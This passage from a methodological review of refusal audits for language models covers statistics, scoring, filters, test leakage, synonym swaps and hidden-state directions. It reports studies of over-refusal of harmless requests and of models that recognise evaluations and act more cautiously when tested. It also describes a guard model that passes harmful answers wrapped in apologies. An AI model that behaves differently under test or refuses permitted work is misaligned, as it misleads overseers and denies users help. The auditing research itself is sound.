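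On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer detected the smaller model's bias (p = 0.093), but JSD still did (p ≈ 0.00002). In simulations with effects of known size, JSD and KL reliably detected moderate effects, while three measures that used only the final answers (the flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient) rarely did better than chance. Mutual information and the phi coefficient detected nothing when a model gave the same answer in 99 of 100 cases. Audits of blatantly harmful requests can have the same problem, because a model that almost always refuses produces very few flips.

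Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a test of bias in decisions such as who should get a loan. Describing a person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a "yes" by an average of 1.00 on the larger Llama model. But none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. This result is weaker evidence against bias than it may appear, because all five measures ignored the direction of the effect. On such measures, paraphrases that raise and lower the odds at random can score as high as a race swap that mostly raises them, just as 16 percent came close to 20 percent in the worked example. A test of the average shift might have distinguished the race swap from the paraphrases.

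Paraphrases can also change meaning by accident, especially in medicine, where a small rewording can make a symptom sound more serious. These accidental changes raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect. An auditor should have someone read the paraphrases before they are used, and should treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the swap from rewording.

### Sending the same prompt twice

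Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a model refuses a request with probability p and the swap has no effect, it will still refuse one version and answer the other with probability 2p(1 − p). At a refusal rate of 90 percent, randomness alone produces a flip rate of 18 percent.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this randomness by sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Each response was labeled a refusal, a partial refusal or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts received more than one label. These figures aren't directly comparable with an audit's flip rate, because one differing response in 20 was enough for a prompt to count. If a model refuses 19 times and answers once, two of those responses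 picked at random differ only 10 percent of the time.

Lowering the temperature reduced the instability but didn't remove it. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word, 5 to 12 percent of prompts still received more than one label. For one Llama model, a single response matched the majority of five in 98.7 percent of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. Instability also varied by topic. By Larsen's threshold, 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. An auditor should therefore measure randomness on the same requests used for the swap, rather than borrow a figure from another topic.

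In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar propose using a permutation test to separate a swap's effect from this randomness. An auditor can collect many responses to each version and measure the difference between the two sets. The auditor then pools the responses and randomly splits them into two new sets, repeating the split thousands of times. If few of the random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

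Yang and colleagues ran such a test on MedPerturb with ten responses per prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger change than repeat sampling could explain. But 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, so the paraphrases may not explain all of the difference between their results. Even so, repeat sampling can't replace a paraphrase control, because it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

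A test-retest control is a simpler version, in which the auditor sends every prompt twice and counts how many answers change. Young and Matthews did this with 500 patient descriptions at temperature 0, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs received different ratings. They ran both rounds on the second of their two hosting services, so the retest doesn't measure how many ratings changed because of the move between services. A retest is only useful if it covers the same differences in hosting, date and software as the main comparison.

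Some of the remaining noise comes from batching. Servers usually process requests in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly alter the model's probabilities and occasionally change a close decision.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested how often changing the batch conditions affects refusals. In three small models, it flipped 0.51 percent of safety labels, compared with 0.14 percent of labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and found that only 17 were genuine, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16 percent. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a failure to recognise a reworded refusal. In an extension to 15 models, safety labels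 flipped at rates from 0 to 2.39 percent, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 away from it.

Kadadekar also re-ran 55 suspected flips. With ordinary software, 22 flipped again, but none did with software that performs the calculation the same way whatever the batch size. This is strong evidence that batching caused the flips in those models on that hardware, though it doesn't show how often batching changes refusals in large commercial systems. The measured rates are too low to explain a 20 percent flip rate, but they could matter in an audit looking for a handful of failures among thousands of requests. Outsiders can't control a commercial server's batches, but they can send the original, swapped and repeated prompts in random order so that busy periods don't affect one version more than another.

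### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Every measure above depends on labels, and few auditors can read tens of thousands of responses. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to automate the labeling: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained to detect refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge each response.

Phrase searches take little computation but miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared scoring methods with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The phrase search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 other responses. With these error rates, a real fall of 11 percentage points in refusals would appear as a fall of about 6, even if the rates were the same for every entity. The best classifier agreed with the human consensus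 almost as well as the two annotators agreed with each other.

Random scoring errors also create false flips. If a scorer mislabels 5 percent of responses, independently of one another, it will report flips in about 9.5 percent of pairs where the model's decision never changed. The same errors raise the paraphrase baseline, which is another reason to compare the substitution flip rate with it. Errors that depend on the entity are worse because they can create a net shift where there was none. For example, a judge may score a response differently because it names a particular pathogen. One precaution is to replace the entity with a neutral placeholder before passing the response to the judge.

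A judge can also give the same response different labels. Larsen found 154 prompts to which one Qwen model had given five identical responses, and the judge assigned mixed labels for 9 of them. The judge was running at its provider's default temperature, which probably contributed. An auditor can avoid this inconsistency by scoring each distinct response once and reusing the label.

Partial refusals are the hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97 percent of refusals but 49 percent of partial refusals. How an audit counts partial refusals can change its result considerably. In Larsen's study, an average of 24.9 percent of prompts received more than one label when partial refusals had a separate third label, compared with 17.8 percent when they counted as answers and 11.4 percent when they counted as refusals.

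Written rules help keep the labels consistent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics, and as ambiguous if it only asks for missing information. Another auditor might reasonably choose different rules, so it helps to report whether the conclusion holds when partial refusals are counted the other way.

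A person should also check a sample, concentrating on the difficult responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for 100 responses. Two automated judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and matched the human label on 81 of those 89. In 7 of the 8 mismatches, the judges had labelled an answer as a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier called WildGuard agreed with human annotators 96.3 percent of the time, against 90.0 percent for a phrase search, but these figures cover only the responses on which the annotators agreed with each other. The disputed responses were mostly partial refusals, and WildGuard tended to label them as refusals.

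WildGuard is a *guard model*, a separate model that checks prompts and responses for harmful content. Auditors sometimes use a guard's harm verdict in place of a refusal label, assuming that a harmless response to a harmful request must be a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this approach. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training data were labelled "unharmful". The guard apparently learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, and it often approved harmful responses that contained it. Unrelated sentences had almost no effect on its verdicts.

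Several other guards had the same weakness to a lesser degree, including some whose training data isn't public. Two guards trained on more varied examples of safe responses were much less affected. The flaw matters most for responses that apologise and then help, because a guard may react to the apology and record them as safe. An audit that relied on such a guard could conclude that a model had kept refusing when it had started to help.

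### Showing that the behaviour held

McNemar's test can give a non-significant result because the audit was too small, so roughly balanced flips and a non-significant result don't establish that the model treated the two entities alike. With 200 pairs and a flip rate of 16 percent, the test would miss a real 5-point fall in refusals more than half the time.

To claim that the behaviour held, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin m, the largest net shift that would be too small to matter. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tries to reject two possibilities: that refusals fell by m or more, and that they rose by m or more. If it rejects both, the shift lies within the margin. At the usual 5 percent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and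 +m. For a net shift s and a flip rate f, the interval is approximately

s ± 1.645 × √[(f − s²) / n]

In the paraphrase control, s is −0.01, f is 0.16 and n is 200, so the interval runs from −5.7 to +3.7 points. McNemar's statistic was close to zero, but the control fails an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points because the interval extends below −5. The data show only that any drop in refusals from rewording was less than about 5.7 points.

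A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the study's margin was 10 points. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials and therefore reports the tightest margin its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates margins from its data but interprets them more cautiously, as showing which effects are too large to be plausible. To call two things equivalent, researchers must choose the margin in advance, because any result falls inside a wide enough margin.

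The auditor also has to justify the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the tests at 3 and 7 points. For refusals, the margin should depend on the harm. Five extra answers per hundred requests might be tolerable for mild insults but not for help with a dangerous pathogen. If only one direction of change matters, the auditor can drop one of the two tests.

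The number of pairs required depends on the margin and the flip rate. If the true net shift is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f / m²

| Flip rate | Margin ±10 points | Margin ±5 points | Margin ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69 pairs | 275 pairs | 1,713 pairs |
| 16% | 138 pairs | 549 pairs | 3,426 pairs |
| 24% | 206 pairs | 823 pairs | 5,139 pairs |

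Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. Testing a noisier model also takes more pairs, as does testing one with a real but tolerable shift. Singh uses a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives only 396 pairs at a flip rate of 16 percent and a 5-point margin. That is too few, because the result has to pass both one-sided tests, and with 396 pairs it has only about a 60 percent chance of passing both.

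These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but 200 pairs made by putting 10 nationalities into 20 request templates are not, because one confusing template can affect all 10 of its pairs. The auditor can account for this by bootstrapping whole templates, which means repeatedly drawing a sample of 20 templates at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each sample.

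An equivalence test on the net shift also can't rule out flips in opposite directions that cancel out. To claim that individual decisions held, an auditor must further show that the swap's flip rate exceeds the paraphrase's by no more than a stated amount.

### Testing many groups

An audit often covers many entities, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a swap has no effect for any of 20 nationalities, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The swap in the worked example, with a probability of about 0.0005, would still be significant.

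The Bonferroni correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 20 groups, each needs nearly twice as many pairs to keep the same chance of finding a shift of a given size. Holm's method controls false alarms equally well and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest probability with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first probability that exceeds its threshold. With either method, the auditor has to count every test, including those on measures or groups that the final report leaves out.

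An auditor can claim that the behaviour held for all 20 nationalities only if every nationality passes its own equivalence test. Because every test must pass, the claim needs no correction for false alarms, but one unlucky result is enough to rule it out. If each test has an 80 percent chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is about 1 percent, even for a model that treats every nationality identically.

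## Other explanations for a pass or a failure

Good pairs and sound statistics can show that a swap changed a model's refusal rate, but not that refusal training is the reason. A model that learned a principle can still fail because it lacks information about the substitute. It is also possible for a model to pass while relying on a list of triggers, if it recognises the test and refuses more requests of every kind.

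### Effects that shrink near 100 percent

A swap that makes a model slightly more inclined to refuse changes the refusal rate more if the rate starts at 50 percent than if it starts at 95 percent. For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds (logit) of refusal raises a rate of 50 percent to about 62 percent, but a rate of 95 percent to only about 97 percent.

An audit that uses only blatantly harmful requests can therefore pass a model whose refusals do depend on the entity. The ceiling can also mislead an auditor who compares topics, because the same internal effect looks negligible on topics where the model refuses nearly everything and serious on topics where it refuses half the time. Collecting more responses helps, but for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point change, an auditor needs about 1,760 responses to each version, compared with about 250 for the 12-point change.

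Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, encountered this ceiling when they told four models, in six languages, that a conversation was a safety test. In 21 of the 24 model-language combinations, refusals rose more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Two of the exceptions were Gemma-3-27B in Telugu and in Kannada, where it already refused more than 91 percent of harmful requests. Measured in odds, the effect was larger on harmful requests for all four models.

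Economists found a harder version of the problem in hiring audits. An employer calls back applicants who seem good enough, so the auditor sees only whether each résumé passed that threshold. Heckman and Siegelman argued in 1993 that such an audit can show discrimination against either group when there is none, if one group's unseen abilities vary more than the other's. When the résumés are weak, only applicants with exceptional unseen ability pass, and the more variable group gets more callbacks because it has more of them. That group gets fewer callbacks when the résumés are strong, because more of its members fall short.

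The same model fits refusals:

P(refuse) = Φ[(βh + γ − c) / σ]

Here h is how harmful the request is, β is the weight the model gives to harm, and c is the threshold for refusing. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. The auditor wants to know γ, the effect of the entity itself. But the refusal rate also depends on σ, which is how much everything else moves the decision. σ could well be larger for an obscure entity, if the model doesn't reliably identify what the name refers to. The table below shows what happens if γ is zero and σ is 1 for a familiar entity and 2 for an obscure one.

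| Request | Refusals, familiar entity | Refusals, obscure entity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (βh is 1.5 above the threshold) | 93% | 77% |
| Borderline (on the threshold) | 50% | 50% |
| Harmless (1.5 below the threshold) | 7% | 23% |

An auditor who tried only the harmful request would conclude that the model is lenient about the obscure entity, while one who tried only the harmless request would conclude that it is strict. The 16-point gaps affect anyone using the model, but they are poor evidence of a trigger list because their direction depends on which requests the auditor happened to choose.

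*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) showed how to separate γ from σ. If a group's unseen abilities vary more, better qualifications make less difference to its callback rate. An audit that varies the qualifications can therefore use the two groups' slopes to estimate the ratio of their σ values, and then γ. This assumes that β is the same for both groups, which is partly testable because, with several qualifications, each should give the same ratio.

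Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, where better credentials had helped White names more than Black ones. The original gap in callbacks was about 3 percentage points, but the corrected estimates of the effect of race itself ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points. By these estimates, unequal variance had hidden part of the effect. But none of the differences in variance was statistically significant, and the corrected estimates had standard errors of about 4 points. The reanalysis gives little reason to think that unequal variance created the original gap, but it doesn't establish how large the effect was.

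An auditor of refusals can borrow the design by writing each request at several levels of harm, from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, and comparing the whole curves. If one entity's curve is higher than the other's at every level, the entity itself probably has an effect. If the curves cross, as they do in the table, unequal variance is a better explanation. Some of the levels should also fall well below the ceiling.

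### Entities the model doesn't know

A model may answer a request about an obscure pathogen because it doesn't know the pathogen is dangerous, rather than because its refusal training is flawed. To check, the auditor can ask the model what the entity is and whether it has the property that should decide the response. It is best to ask about every entity before the audit, in a separate conversation, because discussing the danger could itself prompt a refusal.

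Suppose the model refuses harmful requests involving 28 of 40 obscure entities, or 70 percent. When asked separately, it correctly classifies 31 of the 40 as dangerous, including all 28 for which it refused. It therefore refuses for 90 percent of the entities it can classify, and only 3 of the 12 apparent failures count against the learned principle, because the other 9 involve entities it didn't classify correctly.

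That result would still fit graded association. The entities a model knows best are also likely to resemble those in its refusal training, so knowledge and refusal would rise together even without a principle. And a model that classifies an entity correctly when asked may not use that knowledge when a request doesn't ask for the classification. Another test is to state the dangerous property in the prompt. A model that only lacked knowledge should start refusing, while one that depends on listed names should keep answering, unless the description itself contains a trigger.

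However, stating the facts doesn't remove every effect of familiarity. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, using rules to keep the text coherent (for example, a total still had to equal the sum of its parts). Every version either gave the model the information it needed or was meant to test whether the model would notice that it was missing.

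All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points. Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the models' wrong answers to these questions matched the original fact, so they weren't simply reciting what they remembered about the real entities. It's unclear why familiar names help. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much familiarity changes refusals, but its results make a modest gap between famous and obscure entities weak evidence that a model follows a list.

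Accuracy was often lower when the researchers replaced half the entities than when they replaced all of them, probably because the remaining real names conflicted with the invented facts around them. A one-word swap in a detailed prompt can create the same kind of conflict. If an auditor changes paracetamol to ibuprofen but leaves paracetamol's daily limit in place, the model may react to the mismatched limit.

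Unfamiliarity can also produce a false pass. If a model responds to a harmful request by saying it has no information about the substance, a scorer may record a refusal, and the pair will look consistent. The auditor can separate these cases by recording the reason given. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for not complying; 70 percent were ethical and only 1 percent concerned a lack of ability. That last share could be much higher in an audit full of obscure names. *MemoReason* included questions that a model should decline because the document didn't contain the answer. Invented names made two models significantly better at declining them and one significantly worse, and had no clear effect on the other six.

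### Filters in front of the model

A test through a public interface measures the deployed system, which includes the model and any input and output filters around it. If an input filter blocks every prompt that contains a certain name, the system will refuse the original request and answer the version with a different name, just as a model with a trigger list would. The auditor would conclude that training had taught the model a list, when the list was in the filter and the model never received the original request. A filter can also hide a model's trigger list by blocking both versions of a request that the model would have treated differently.

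How often filters block requests varies widely. They blocked 2 percent of requests in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. In *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models can identify harmful jokes, blocked or empty responses made up well under 1 percent of the samples. But *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, reports that a content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. If the benchmark had counted blocks as wrong answers, the model would have scored about 2 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, didn't have this problem, so an auditor can't assume that all of a provider's models use the same filter.

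Filters can misjudge a topic as well as a word. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes four harmless creative prompts that Claude Fable 5 rejected as "violative cyber content". Several more attempts got the same result. Repeating a request therefore can't show whether a filter blocked it or the model itself always refuses it.

Some blocks are easy to identify because the interface returns an error or an empty response. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts an error from Microsoft's Azure filter as a refusal but flags it separately. *Harm or Humor* records blocked samples as if the model had classified them as harmful. That is a cautious choice for its purpose, but in a substitution audit it would attribute the filter's decisions to the model. If blocks are flagged, the auditor can report results for the whole system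 and for only the requests that reached the model. The second set of results needs careful interpretation because the requests that get past a filter aren't a random sample.

If no error appears, the auditor can run the pairs on the same model through another host with different filters, or on a private copy if the weights are public. A difference that disappears there probably came from the filter, although hosts can also run altered versions of a model. Some systems send certain requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the providers it examined disclosed this routing in its responses, so an outsider can't always tell which model wrote a refusal.

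### Published pairs in the training data

Once an auditor publishes a set of pairs, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. A model can then pass by repeating the expected responses to those requests. Its developer might also add refusals for every entity in the published set, which would lengthen the model's list of triggers without teaching it a principle. Either would produce a false pass, which an auditor can check for by writing new pairs to the same design and comparing the results.

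*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026; first posted in March 2025) did this for judgments about whether someone had broken a rule. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent disturbance. A noisy dog violates both the wording and the purpose, a guide dog violates only the wording, and a badly behaved monkey violates only the purpose. The researchers wrote matching cases that had never been online, replacing the guide dog with a service dog and the monkey with a squawking parrot. They gave the old or the new cases to 115 people and to four language models whose training data ended before the new cases existed.

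The wording and purpose of the rule strongly influenced every model's judgments of both the old and new cases, so memory of the published cases can't fully explain those judgments. But the models gave less weight to the wording and more to the purpose in the new cases. People also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, which suggests that the new cases differed in some subtle way. Without the human data, the models' shift might have looked like the effect of memorising the old cases. The shift was larger in the models than in people, though, so memorisation may still have contributed.

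An auditor of refusals should likewise have people judge both the old and new pairs before attributing a difference to leaked data. The new pairs also stay useful only for a short time. When Nunes and colleagues repeated the study with newer models, their cases were already online, so they could no longer claim that the models hadn't seen them. Keeping some pairs private makes them useful for longer, if the auditor doesn't send them to a provider that trains on users' requests.

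### Models that recognise a test

A substitution audit may send hundreds of short, blunt requests that differ by one word, something few real users would do. If the model recognises the test and becomes more cautious, it may refuse requests it would answer in ordinary use.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to say whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did best in its family. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 on an earlier set of transcripts. Both studies asked the models directly, so they don't show how often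 models consider the question unprompted.

In an experiment by Garg, Mitra and colleagues, telling models that a conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average, and of harmless ones by 3.9. The experiment also compared two notes that told the model its responses were logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by a safety team. The safety note didn't mention a test, but it produced 4.6 points more refusals of harmful requests than the product note. However, a model may treat such a note as an instruction to be careful, and being told about a test isn't the same as noticing one.

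Evidence on unprompted recognition is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, since *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that recognition and refusal partly share internal components, but that stated recognition explains little of the link between them.

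The main danger for a substitution audit is a false pass. A model with a short list of triggers might recognize the audit and become more cautious, refusing requests about unlisted entities that it would answer for ordinary users. The harmless requests meant to detect excessive caution may not detect this kind. In English, the explicit test notice raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.6 for harmful ones. Recognizing the test can also cause a false failure if one version of a request looks more like a test than the other, which might happen when one uses an invented name.

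An auditor can check for both problems by placing the pairs in realistic conversations and seeing whether the swap's effect changes. The auditor can also separately ask the model whether each version looks like a test, to see whether the two are equally recognisable as tests. Another check is to add an explicit test notice to half of the runs. If a difference between two entities disappears when the notice is present, an ordinary audit could also miss that difference when the model recognises the test.

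### Changes between one run and the next

Providers sometimes change a system without announcing it. If an auditor runs the original requests in March and the swapped ones in April, a change between the two runs can look like an effect of the swap, or cancel out a real one. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety filter as a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same. Such a change could affect refusals as much as new weights would.

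*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 public access points from ten providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that these undisclosed changes are widespread, even for models with public weights. The method detects shifts in the probabilities of individual tokens, and many of these shifts may be too small to affect a refusal.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports a paired audit repeated over 13 months. Models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, only one of the four original models was still available under the same name by the same route, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. But every model in every round showed that preference,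 including the successors of the retired models. An old audit may therefore still be right about the direction of a model's bias when its exact figures are out of date. The study measured investment decisions, so it is unknown whether the same is true of refusals.

Using a dated model name instead of a general one such as "GPT-5" reduces the risk that the system changes during the audit. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or versioned names, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify which system was actually running. The filters may also change while the dated name stays the same. Sending requests in random order, which guards against batching effects, helps here too. The auditor should also resend a fixed set of requests at the start, middle and end of the audit. If those responses shift by more than repeat sampling would explain, the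 auditor should rerun both halves of every pair.

### Choosing the next test

The auditor should exclude filter blocks first, because the other explanations concern responses that the model itself wrote. The auditor can then use the pattern of results to narrow down the remaining explanations.

| Observed pattern | Live explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all harmful requests refused, before and after the swap | learned principle, broad list, blanket refusal, ceiling, test recognition | add milder and harmless requests, then place the pairs in realistic conversations |
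| Familiar entity refused, obscure one answered | trigger list, graded association, missing knowledge | ask the model to classify the entity, then state its dangerous property in the prompt |
| Obscure entity refused less when harmful and more when harmless | unequal variance, missing knowledge | compare refusal curves over several levels of harm |
| Error or empty response for one version only | keyword filter, technical fault | resend the request, then try another host or a private copy |
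| Published pairs pass, new pairs fail | leaked pairs, new pairs that differ in meaning | have people judge both sets without seeing the responses |
| Bare requests pass, realistic conversations fail | test recognition, influence of the added context | vary the context, and add a test notice to half of the runs |
| Same pairs, different result from an earlier audit | silent update, new filter, sampling noise | rerun both halves together, with repeated control requests |

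## Swapping words, medicines and products

Replacing a word with a synonym is about the smallest swap an auditor can make. If the request still means the same thing, a change in the refusal rate can only come from the wording or the model's associations with it. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### One word in a harmless request

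The requests came from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of prompts that look harmful but have a safe answer. For each harmless request that a model had refused, the researchers found the word that contributed most to the refusal. Another language model then replaced it with a synonym not associated with harm. As a control, the researchers also replaced a word that barely affected the refusal. All eight models received the same rewritten texts and answered each one ten times.

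Replacing the influential word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the inert word changed it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error for every model.

The upper end of that range probably overstates the effect of wording, because some of the synonyms changed the request. Two language models not used for the rewriting judged whether the two requests in each pair asked for the same thing. One accepted 61 percent of the swaps and the other 79 percent, compared with 86 and 97 percent of the control swaps. On the pairs that both accepted, replacing the influential word lowered refusals by 2 to 16 points. No person checked the pairs, and the models may have counted the loss of an alarming word as a change of meaning.

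The differences between models partly reflect their different starting refusal rates. In a related run, the researchers used each model's own ranking of words to choose the replacement. Llama-3.2-3B went from refusing 12.7 percent of the harmless requests to about 7.5 percent, and Qwen3.5-4B went from 92.9 percent to about 65 percent. Llama's drop was much smaller in percentage points but larger as a share of its starting rate (41 percent against 30 percent).

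Refusals of harmful requests also fell somewhat when a word changed, so this sensitivity isn't confined to over-refusal.

### A direction that alarming words share

As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The state just before the response begins strongly influences whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether different alarming words shift that state in the same direction.

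They made 24 pairs of words, each with one harmful and one neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". They then added every word to the end of each of 96 prompts. For prompt p and word pair w, the quantity of interest is the difference between two hidden states:

D(p, w) = h(p, harmful word) − h(p, neutral word)

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of tacking an extra word onto a prompt. Because every prompt meets every word pair, the researchers could split the difference into four parts:

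D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the shift common to all prompts and words, A is the part specific to the prompt, B is the part specific to the word, and I is the remainder for each combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, the common shift made up 30 percent of the total (measured as squared length) and the word-specific part only 15 percent. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusals.

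The researchers checked whether the direction was an artefact of those particular words by recalculating it without the prompts and words they were about to test. The unseen harmful word still moved the state the expected way in 95 percent of combinations, and larger shifts tended to come with larger rises in refusal (a rank correlation of 0.65). They also added a multiple of each model's own direction to its hidden states, which raised its refusals by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

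A shared direction isn't by itself evidence against a trigger list, since every word on a list could act through the same direction. Ranking the vocabulary gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues appended 71,583 words, one at a time, to 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the model's state along the direction. They then took 40 words from across the ranking and counted refusals on new prompts. The change in refusals climbed with each band of the ranking, from a drop of about 17 points in the bottom band to a rise of about 37 points in the top. If the model used a sharp list, most words would have no effect and a few would have a large one.

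Similar words also had similar effects. A regression based only on the numbers a model uses to represent a word predicted the word's shift with a rank correlation of 0.78, even for words whose stems were missing from the fitting data. This fits graded association, in which an unlisted word has some of the effect of similar words.

The surrounding text matters too. "Bomb" ranked above 97 percent of words when it followed requests that the model already tended to refuse, but above only 70 percent when it followed clearly harmless ones. The word "kill" appears in both safe and unsafe prompts in *XSTest*, yet the hidden state's position along the direction separated the two kinds almost perfectly, which no list of single words could do.

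It's harder to rule out that the model applies a learned principle but misreads the request. An alarming word is some evidence of what a user wants. When the researchers appended ten strongly alarming words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request, which looks more like a misreading than a reflex. The synonym swaps are harder to explain this way, at least where the meaning stayed the same, so graded association seems the best fit overall. Zhang and colleagues tested no closed model, though, and they note that their experiments don't show that safety training created the direction.

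### Contrast tests for over-refusal

*XSTest* and *OR-Bench* work roughly the other way round from a synonym swap, keeping the alarming vocabulary and changing whether the request is harmful.

*XSTest* sorts its safe prompts into ten types, including questions about discrimination against nonsensical groups and about the privacy of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand, using a fairly strict definition of a full refusal. If a user asked about smashing a piñata and the model only suggested decorating it, they counted that as a full refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) later extended the design to 12 types and 580 prompts.

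*OR-Bench* used automation to write about 80,000 prompts. In a typical borderline prompt, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Researchers most often use its hard set of 1,319 harmless prompts and its toxic set of 655 harmful ones. The prompts in the two sets aren't paired, so *OR-Bench* can show that a model treats the sets differently, but not which difference between them it responds to. A good score is evidence that the model isn't using a crude list of words, but it doesn't establish that the model follows a principle, because context-sensitive associations would also separate most of the prompts.

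Recent scores vary widely. Qwen3.5-4B, the main model in the word study, refused 98.6 percent of the toxic set and 88.6 percent of the hard set, so it barely distinguished them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model refused 76.0 percent of the unsafe prompts in *XSTest* and 9.2 percent of the safe ones immediately after safety fine-tuning on a fixed refusal.

For frontier models, the classic sets are close to saturated, and many of the remaining refusals may not come from the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports an over-refusal rate of 23.6 percent for Claude Opus 5 on the hard set, but a filter blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts and the model itself refused only 6.2 percent. The scoring method matters almost as much. Across all the public prompts in that screening, a phrase search put refusals at 32.8 percent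 for GPT-5 mini and 7.0 percent for Opus 5. Automated judges put them at 20.9 and 11.5 percent, which shrinks the gap between the two models from about 26 points to 9.

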